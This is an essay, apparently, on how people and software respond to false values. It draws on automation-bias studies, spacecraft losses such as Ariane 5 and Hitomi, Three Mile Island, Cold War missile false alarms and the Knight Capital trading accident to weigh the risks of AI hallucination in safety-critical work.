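Whether reviewers catch an error depends partly on whether they see the original text or the AI's account of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF. Adding the relevant passages made them faster and less reliant on the AI. AI-written explanations also made them faster, but they trusted the AI more and caught fewer errors. The passages helped less with summaries and lists, where accuracy was slightly lower than with the PDF alone. An AI summary of forty pages of valve records would be in this category.

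A better interface can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy barely changed.

**Displaying uncertainty** has the most direct evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the average. A traffic light would also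 help less with a valve rating, because the three models would have no way to check it.

In Skitka's experiments, neither an instruction to verify the aid's messages nor the word "Verify" on each one reduced errors. Explaining how automation misleads people reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more. The effect of Stein's proposal to name a responsible person for each judgment may therefore depend on whether that person feels accountable.

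### When a person with AI makes fewer errors

People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided physicians. In a famous case of justified refusal, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer's report of incoming missiles in 1983.

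Automation bias may also be weaker at work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. The studies that did find bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence for it.

AI help often improves average results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. It also cites meta-analyses that found an average benefit on several diagnostic measures, though with substantial risks of bias.

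Skitka's table shows how both findings can be true. With the aid, participants gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and 6.2 fewer on the 12 it got wrong, a gain of 0.13 per event when the aid works and a loss of 0.52 when it fails. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would reduce total errors as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. Stein cites a study of US clinicians in which accurate AI raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and biased AI lowered it by 11.3. By the same calculation, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were biased in 20% to 28% of cases.

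Many AI tools are already better than that, so a plant that adopts one may well make fewer mistakes. Skitka's rates imply that an aid that failed 1% of the time would prevent about 24 errors for each one it caused. But this ratio treats all errors as equally harmful. An engineer who misreads a nameplate gets one valve wrong, while an assistant shared by many plants could give 25 of them the same false rating before anyone notices.

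## Spaceflight accidents in which software trusted a false value

A person can stop to check an AI's output, but most software can't. Five spacecraft losses between 1996 and 2016 show what can happen when a program receives a false value in a valid format. None involved a language model, but they are useful here because official investigators traced each false value from its source to the command that did the damage, sometimes with timings to the second.

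### Ariane 5 and the error message read as flight data

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. It carried two identical units that measured its orientation and speed, one active and one on standby. Each ran a program that aligned the unit on the launch pad. On the older Ariane 4, this program kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a halted countdown could restart quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its developers left it in.

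In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions (1996) describes how the program converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and at 36.7 seconds the number no longer fitted. The standby unit shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later so did the active unit, which ran the same software.

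The active unit then sent diagnostic data about its fault. The flight computer read this data as the rocket's orientation and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart 2.3 seconds after the standby unit failed.

Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, the engineers replaced the two units with software models, so they never tested the real program with Ariane 5's speeds before launch.

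The oversized number was harmless because nothing in flight needed it. The damage came from a rule that a unit must shut down after any software error. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, when the other unit is probably healthy. The Lions report recommends switching off the alignment program at lift-off, testing the complete system with real equipment, checking the range of every variable, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

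### Two landings on Mars

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and was never heard from again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early because of a brief false signal. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the investigators could not confirm this, but they had little doubt.

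The lander's touchdown sensors were known to give a momentary false signal when the legs unfolded. According to Dr. Dobb's, the programmers were required to make the software ignore such events, but the requirements did not describe them specifically, and the software did not handle them properly. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that two consecutive readings were enough for the software to register a landing. When the software started to use the touchdown signal at a height of 40 metres, a landing was already registered, so it cut the engines.

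Spaceflight Now quotes Thomas Young, of an independent review team, as saying the legs unfolded at a height of about 4.8 kilometres. The lander was due to pass that height between 50 and 110 seconds before landing, so the false signal probably stayed in memory for about a minute. Dr. Dobb's gives an impact speed of 22 metres per second, which under Martian gravity implies that the lander then fell the last 40 metres in 2.2 seconds.

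More than 50 senior specialists had listed ways the landing could fail, including this one. They accepted the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing, which was wrong. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan required proof that the software could ignore brief signals, and that engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting the wiring. It recommends writing such signals into the software requirements and repeating tests after a repair. JPL's main recommendation for the next lander was to send data during the descent.

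The European test lander Schiaparelli did send data, so its crash on 19 October 2016 is much better documented. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor flagged that it had reached its limit, and while the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that limit, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

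The developers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that a preflight simulation had exceeded, this would have added an error of about 2 degrees. The flag lasted much longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

About a minute later the radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. The software calculated altitude roughly as

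altitude = radar distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the software calculated a height of about −3.6 kilometres when the true height was 3.7 kilometres. It detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. But its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault, and that the lander couldn't land without the radar, so after five seconds the software accepted the radar reading and combined it with the false angle.

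The software released the parachute because the false altitude was below the release height. It then fired the thrusters, which it would switch off once the lander's energy fell below a set value. Energy per kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is gravity, *h* is altitude and *v* is speed. At −3.6 kilometres, *gh* is about −13,000 joules per kilogram, so the total would have been negative at any speed below about 160 metres per second. The thrusters stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

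Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks against physics, for example that altitude can't be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The investigators thought Schiaparelli could still have landed after the sensor error, because the radar could have helped work out which way was up. They also noted that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other weaknesses.

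### Hitomi and the rotation that did not exist

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray satellite. It had been in orbit for five weeks when it broke up on 26 March 2016. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency, traces the loss to an estimate of how far the satellite's gyroscope was off. The software calculated rotation as

rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated gyroscope error

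After each turn towards a new target, the software reset this estimate, which briefly jumped to a high value until a star-tracking camera corrected it. At about 04:10 Japanese time, the camera lost its lock on the stars just after the reset, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was still, but the software calculated that it was turning and tried to stop it with spinning wheels inside the satellite, which made it start to turn.

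The star tracker recovered about four minutes later and correctly reported where the satellite was pointing. An error of 21.7 degrees per hour grows to about 1.4 degrees in that time. The software ignored any star tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, so it rejected the correct reading and kept using the false estimate. The designers had added this rule to filter out noise from the star tracker.

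A separate sensor could have shown that the satellite was turning away from the Sun. The software didn't use it for this because the sensor's accurate field of view was narrower than the range of directions in which the satellite normally pointed, and the designers worried that it would interrupt observations unnecessarily. Over the next six hours, ground stations received three batches of data showing the wrong orientation, two of which also showed low power, but nobody intervened.

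By about 10:08 the wheels had reached their limit and the satellite went into safe mode. It needed its thrusters to turn towards the Sun, but their settings were wrong. A contractor's operator had calculated new settings on 25 February without converting certain negative numbers to positive. The operator didn't know about this step, and there was no manual for it. A colleague who was asked verbally to run a simulation didn't realise it was meant to check these settings. Controllers sent the wrong settings to the satellite on 28 February, where they had no effect for 27 days.

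The thrusters then sped up the rotation they should have stopped. JAXA calculates that the bases of the solar panels would fail at a rotation rate of about 150 degrees per second, about 25,000 times the false rate that started the sequence. The satellite broke up at about 10:37.

JAXA recommends that software not reject a star tracker for long periods, and that it use independent evidence such as a Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. It also recommends that operators test new settings in a simulator before sending them. JAXA traces the loss as well to a project that gave more weight to observing time than to the satellite's safety.

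### Mars Climate Orbiter and the wrong unit

A false value can also cause damage slowly, even while people are looking at the results. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999 after a nine-month flight, during which it regularly fired small thrusters to slow its internal wheels. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and software on the ground calculated the size of that push for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software gave the result in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators accounted for only about 22% of each push.

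Formatting errors kept the navigators from using these files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use them in April, they noticed that something was wrong. But most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and they could measure speed directly only along that line. They discussed the problem by email instead of entering it in the formal reporting system, which would have kept it open until someone resolved it.

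The spacecraft's own software used the right unit and sent its calculations to Earth. The navigators didn't learn that this data existed until long after launch. Comparing it with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

The spacecraft was supposed to fly 226 kilometres above Mars on its first pass. In the last week the navigators lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival they lowered it to as little as 110. The engineers thought the spacecraft could survive down to 80 kilometres. They had discussed a last correction to raise the orbit but had not prepared one. Later calculations put the true height at 57 kilometres. Engineers found the wrong unit six days after the loss.

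The investigators recommended auditing the units in all data passed between the teams, comparing several navigation methods, and encouraging staff to press their concerns until someone resolved them. A statement in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* attributes the loss more to the failure of the checks that should have detected the error than to the error itself. That seems fair, since the navigators had several warnings and about five months to find the error.

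### The five accidents compared

| Accident | False value | What accepted it | Missing check | Time from error to loss | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Diagnostic data in place of orientation | Flight computer | A test with the new rocket's trajectory | About 2 seconds | Test real equipment; check the range of every variable |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable cause) | A landing signal in mid-air | Engine shutdown software | A test with brief false signals | About a minute, then 2 seconds after engine shutdown | Put such signals in the requirements; send data during descent |
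| Schiaparelli, 2016 | An angle wrong by 165 degrees, then an altitude below ground | Landing software | Whether the altitude was possible | About 2 minutes | Check values against physics |
| Hitomi, 2016 | A rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour | Pointing software | Comparison with the Sun sensor; simulation of thruster settings | About 6.5 hours | Use independent sensors; test new settings first |
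| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Thruster pushes too small by a factor of 4.45 | Navigation software and navigators | Comparison with the spacecraft's own data | About 5 months | Audit units; compare navigation methods |

### Where the comparison with hallucination holds

In each case, the software received the kind of data it expected, and nothing in the format showed that the content was false. Schiaparelli's altitude was absurd, and one line of code could have rejected it. But a satellite could quite possibly rotate at 21.7 degrees per hour, or one turn in about 17 hours, and the orbiter's thruster figures were also small and reasonable. Most hallucinations are more like these last two examples, so a check of the kind Tolker-Nielsen recommends would not catch the false valve rating of 25 bar.

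Detecting a plausible but false value requires a second source, and one was available in three of the accidents. Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. Hitomi's solar panels were producing too little power. Mars Climate Orbiter was sending the correct figures to Earth.

Hitomi also shows that a check can make things worse if it compares new information with a value that is already false. Suppose a plant's software flags any reading that disagrees with its equipment database, and the database contains a figure of 25 bar that an AI invented. A technician who correctly enters 16 bar from the nameplate would get an error message.

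The failure of Ariane's backup unit shows why two copies of one AI model shouldn't be treated as independent checks. The backup's hardware worked, but it had the same design error as the primary unit, an example of common-cause failure. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem for AI, because both Ariane units were bound to fail on that trajectory, whereas a model asked the same question twice may invent two different answers. Such a disagreement would give someone a reason to investigate, but the copies may also agree on a wrong answer.

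### Where the comparison fails

The faults in these accidents were repeatable. Investigators fed the Ariane software the real trajectory and got the same failure. JAXA reproduced Hitomi's behaviour in simulations, and RocketSTEM's *Why did Schiaparelli crash during landing?* (2017) reports that engineers did the same for Schiaparelli. Chance partly determined the triggers, such as how a parachute swung or how many bright stars were in view, but the software responded the same way to the same inputs.

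The investigators' advice on testing therefore works better for ordinary software than for a language model. One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault, and engineers could then have removed it by changing a line of code. Fixing Hitomi's fault required only removing a few minus signs. A model that fabricates a valve rating in one run out of a hundred has a 99% chance of passing a single test, and when it fails, engineers have no line of code to correct.

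Lions' advice that a sensor should always send its best estimate doesn't suit AI models well either. A sensor's estimate rests on a measurement, even if a poor one, while a model's best guess at a rating that appears in none of its documents rests on what such ratings usually are. "I don't know" would be much more useful, but the receiving program must be able to recognise that answer. Ariane's active unit did report that it had failed, but the flight computer read the report as flight data and steered by it.

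In most of the accidents, software also acted on the false value with no person in between. Mars Climate Orbiter did have navigators in between, so it is probably the closest match to how nuclear plants and space agencies use language models today. One team sent another a figure in a file that looked official, and the people who used it had doubts but no quick way to settle them.

The five cases can't show how often software acts on a false value, because all five ended in a loss. Nobody writes an official report when a program rejects a false altitude. Lions notes that reviewers on a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of potential failures.

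A hallucination could also be much harder to trace. The Ariane investigators recovered both units and read the error from their memory. If a valve cracked because of an invented rating, investigators would find "25 bar" in the database. But they could discover that a model had invented it only if the plant had kept the summary, the instructions given to the model and a record of which version wrote the summary. Without those, they would probably attribute the number to a typing mistake.

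## Nuclear plant events and false attack warnings

The operators of a nuclear plant can usually shut the reactor down, whereas a Mars lander has no safe state during its descent. Computer faults led to shutdowns at two American reactors, one in 2006 and one in 2008, and both events ended safely. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor also shut down, but the operators then misread its condition and cut off most of its cooling water. The officers who watched for missile attacks during the Cold War had no equivalent to a shutdown.

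### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island's second reactor shut down automatically within seconds of a fault elsewhere in the plant. A relief valve in the cooling system had opened to let off pressure. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

A light in the control room showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs of a leak.

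Emergency pumps had started automatically, as designed. But the operators saw a high water level in one part of the system and worried that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then without water for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open.

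The light correctly showed that the control system had sent the signal. A language model could cause the same confusion by summarizing a logged order to close a valve as "the valve is closed." The next reader would have no way of knowing that nobody had checked the valve.

The operators had little help finding the mistake. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Their emergency procedure for a stuck valve contained no explanation that coolant would keep escaping until they closed a second valve.

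The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the lesson on to other plants.

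### Two shutdowns that ended safely

On 19 August 2006, both pumps that circulate water through the core of Browns Ferry Unit 3, in Alabama, stopped because their controllers no longer responded. The NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) traces the failure to excessive traffic on the plant's internal network. Every device on such a network has to read each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and too many messages can make a device freeze. The two pump controllers failed together because they shared the network, which is typical of a common-cause failure.

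The controller of a water-purification system failed at the same moment. The plant's owner could not determine whether that controller had flooded the network with traffic or had also failed because of the excess traffic. A spokesman told The Register (2007) that the network had no outside connection.

A reactor of this type can become unstable at high power when little water is flowing through it. The plant's procedures required a shutdown, and the operators carried it out by hand. Staff later disconnected the pump controllers from the network and developed a firewall to limit the traffic reaching them.

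Hatch Unit 2, in Georgia, shut down automatically on 7 March 2008. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that an engineer had installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update was meant to synchronize the data on the two machines. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. According to a passage quoted in Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, the safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel.

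The engineer didn't know that a restart would have this effect. According to a company spokeswoman quoted in *Software update takes out nuclear power plant* (2008), other staff had already discovered that the two systems were communicating but had not yet acted on it. Engineers then physically removed the connections.

Both events ended safely partly because nobody had to work out the cause before responding. The Browns Ferry operators needed to know only that the pumps had stopped, and a low reading was enough to trigger Hatch's safety systems. The network fault at Browns Ferry also didn't disable any safety equipment. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators had to identify a leak while the plant was still losing water.

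Designers commonly build protection systems to treat a missing signal as a sign of danger. If the restart at Hatch had instead filled the gap with a normal water level, the safety systems would have done nothing, even if the water had really been falling. For the same reason, a blank field would usually be safer than a language model's guess.

### What a shutdown costs

Hatch Unit 2 was offline for 48 hours. It produces about 900 megawatts of electricity, so it lost roughly 43,000 megawatt-hours of output. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that output is worth about $2.2 million.

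The Commission's middle estimate of the cost of Three Mile Island was $1.4 billion, assuming the reactor would run again, which it never did. If a shutdown would prevent an accident of that size, spending $2.2 million on it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds about one in 650. Adjusting the accident's cost for inflation since 1979 would strengthen the case for shutting down. A plant can therefore tolerate many false alarms for each real one.

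Shutting down carries some risk, though. Pumps that normally stand idle may have to start, and the fuel needs cooling for a long time afterwards. Three Mile Island began with a routine automatic shutdown. The NRC complained that the Browns Ferry event had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems", and a plant that shut down on a false alarm every week would give those systems many more chances to fail.

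This default also protects only against false values that look dangerous. It wouldn't help in the case of the steel vessel, where an error in an AI-written analysis led to the temperature alarm being set too high, because that alarm doesn't go off.

### How the missile warning system worked

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, collected missile launch data at its headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers sent their analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles.

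Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to track the missile itself. Something that fooled one kind of sensor was unlikely to fool the other. Data from the satellites and from one type of radar also went to SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD.

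A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a phone call about it at four in the morning. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

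Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three conference calls, each with more senior people than the last. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 first-level calls about possible threats to North America, roughly two a week. Four cases went to the second level, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One of the four was a real launch of Soviet missiles in a training exercise. As of October 1980, nobody had convened the third level, which included the president.

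### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers sent a simulated Soviet attack to its live screens and to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, since a test scenario is supposed to look like an attack.

The alert reached the second conference level. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. In his account for Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown stated that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

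SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than a minute. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers conclusively rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the data appeared. Either delay would have used up much of the time available if the missiles had come from a nearby submarine.

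The cause seems less clear than it is in the many accounts that blame a training tape loaded by mistake, including PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that engineers were testing software with a simulated attack, which somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. They never determined whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

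NORAD then stopped testing software on the live system. The US government's audit office, the GAO, put the cost of a separate test centre at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

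The first false numbers, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on them. The next came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

| Minutes after the first false number | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screens show 2 missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
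| 6 | SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles, and the duty officer starts a first-level conference |
| Shortly after 12 | The Pentagon's screens show 220 missiles that have already landed, and the conference moves to the second level |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC phoned NORAD almost at once, and NORAD's staff saw no missiles. The chip was in the equipment that sent messages out, while NORAD's own screens got their data by another route. The staff could therefore contradict the warning, but they had no way to see that their own equipment was sending it.

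Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, different posts had different numbers, and the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack. The duty officer at the Pentagon called the second-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Once he had called it, the rules required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

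On 6 June the false numbers appeared again while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. A program installed after the first alarm to block such messages failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

NORAD and SAC then made cheap, sensible changes. NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and added a screen that showed what it was sending. SAC added a boundary check by telling its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

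The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The date of the calls is uncertain. The National Security Archive places them in November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports this, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had said, so the details may be unreliable. Still, the story suggests the false warning nearly reached the president.

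### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The usual explanation is that the system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missile engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command bunker near Moscow. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very tense.

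Petrov reported a false alarm instead, so the warning was not passed on as an attack. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later gave two main reasons: a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it could have detected the missiles only some minutes later, so Petrov had to decide before the best independent evidence was available.

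Petrov was right, but his first reason, that the attack was too small to be real, would have been a poor guide in November 1979. The false attack then had 1,400 missiles and looked exactly as an officer would expect a real one to look. Radar would have shown that both alarms were false.

### Why a warning system has no safe default

Officers who ignore a real attack may lose the bombers, the command posts and the chance to respond, but acting on a false warning may start a nuclear war. Neither choice is safe, so officers have no equivalent to shutting down a reactor. Making the sensors less sensitive wouldn't solve the problem. Hart and Goldwater point out that other natural events produce heat signals like a missile's, and sensors that ignored all of them might also miss a launch.

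Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) closest option to a safe default was starting its bombers' engines. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that SAC had to do this after any warning, however unlikely, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape. SAC could quickly reverse this step, which was much less drastic than the older practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

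But the Soviet Union might have seen the bombers preparing and begun to prepare its own forces. When reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction in 1980, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Power plants don't have this form of coupling, since one reactor shutting down doesn't make others speed up.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985, however, the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, since SAC prepared its bombers within two minutes but never ordered them to take off.

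The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. Petrov's case shows that an officer can remain sceptical when tension is high, but it is a single example.

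False alarms can also make people too sceptical. Brown worried that officers would ignore a real warning after so many false ones. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began during the search for the source of the false data.

### What this means for AI-written assessments

These events show what kind of evidence exposed false warnings, and some of that evidence would be missing if a language model hallucinated an attack. In June 1980, the faulty chip inserted twos at random, so different command posts saw different attacks. If a model wrote one assessment for all of them, they would all see the same coherent account. No language model took part in any of these events, so they can't show how often a model would invent an attack or whether an officer would believe it.

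The simulated attack of November 1979 is a closer comparison, because its content was plausible. Officers rejected it because they could check sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Suppose a model read all the sensor data and wrote that satellites had detected 40 launches and radar had confirmed them. If the model had invented the radar confirmation, an officer who read only the model's summary would see two sources in agreement and have less reason to check. A direct display of the radar data next to the summary could reveal the error in seconds.

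A model might still be useful in such a system, for instance to flag that SAC and the Pentagon were displaying different numbers. Officers could check that quickly by phone. A written judgement about whether an attack was real would take longer to check, and even a correct one would use up some of the few minutes available.

The good outcomes are also weak evidence that people will catch the next false alarm. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them. At least five more followed between October 1979 and June 1980. Even if each alarm had a one in ten chance of leading to disaster, there would be a 28% chance of getting through twelve without a disaster. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a nuclear war started by any of the twelve might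 have left nobody to report it.

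## Market events set off by faulty programs and false news

Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so investigators can often follow a market accident second by second. Seven events since 2008 show how markets respond to bad information, which entered through a trading firm's own software, the news, or the prices that programs use to value collateral. But an ordinary order was enough to set off the flash crash of 2010. None of the seven began with an AI hallucination, though in one case a search program seems to have supplied a false date.

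### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traces how the accident happened.

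Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in it, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

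When the market opened at 9:30, the flag therefore had a different meaning on the eighth server than on the other seven. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

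The first warnings had come 90 minutes before the opening. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. If the position grew steadily to its final $6.65 billion, it passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic limit could have prevented nearly all the loss.

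The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders began to trigger Power Peg on those servers too.

In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Prices could recover once Knight stopped, but Knight had bought at prices it had pushed up and sold at prices it had pushed down. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six stocks. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. It also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

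Knight had suffered a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise to quote prices on Monday morning. The error was much like the one that put a simulated attack on NORAD's live screens. Knight fixed the system concerned but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A nuclear plant's staff would make the same mistake if they corrected an invented valve rating without asking how it got into the database.

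### The flash crash of 2010

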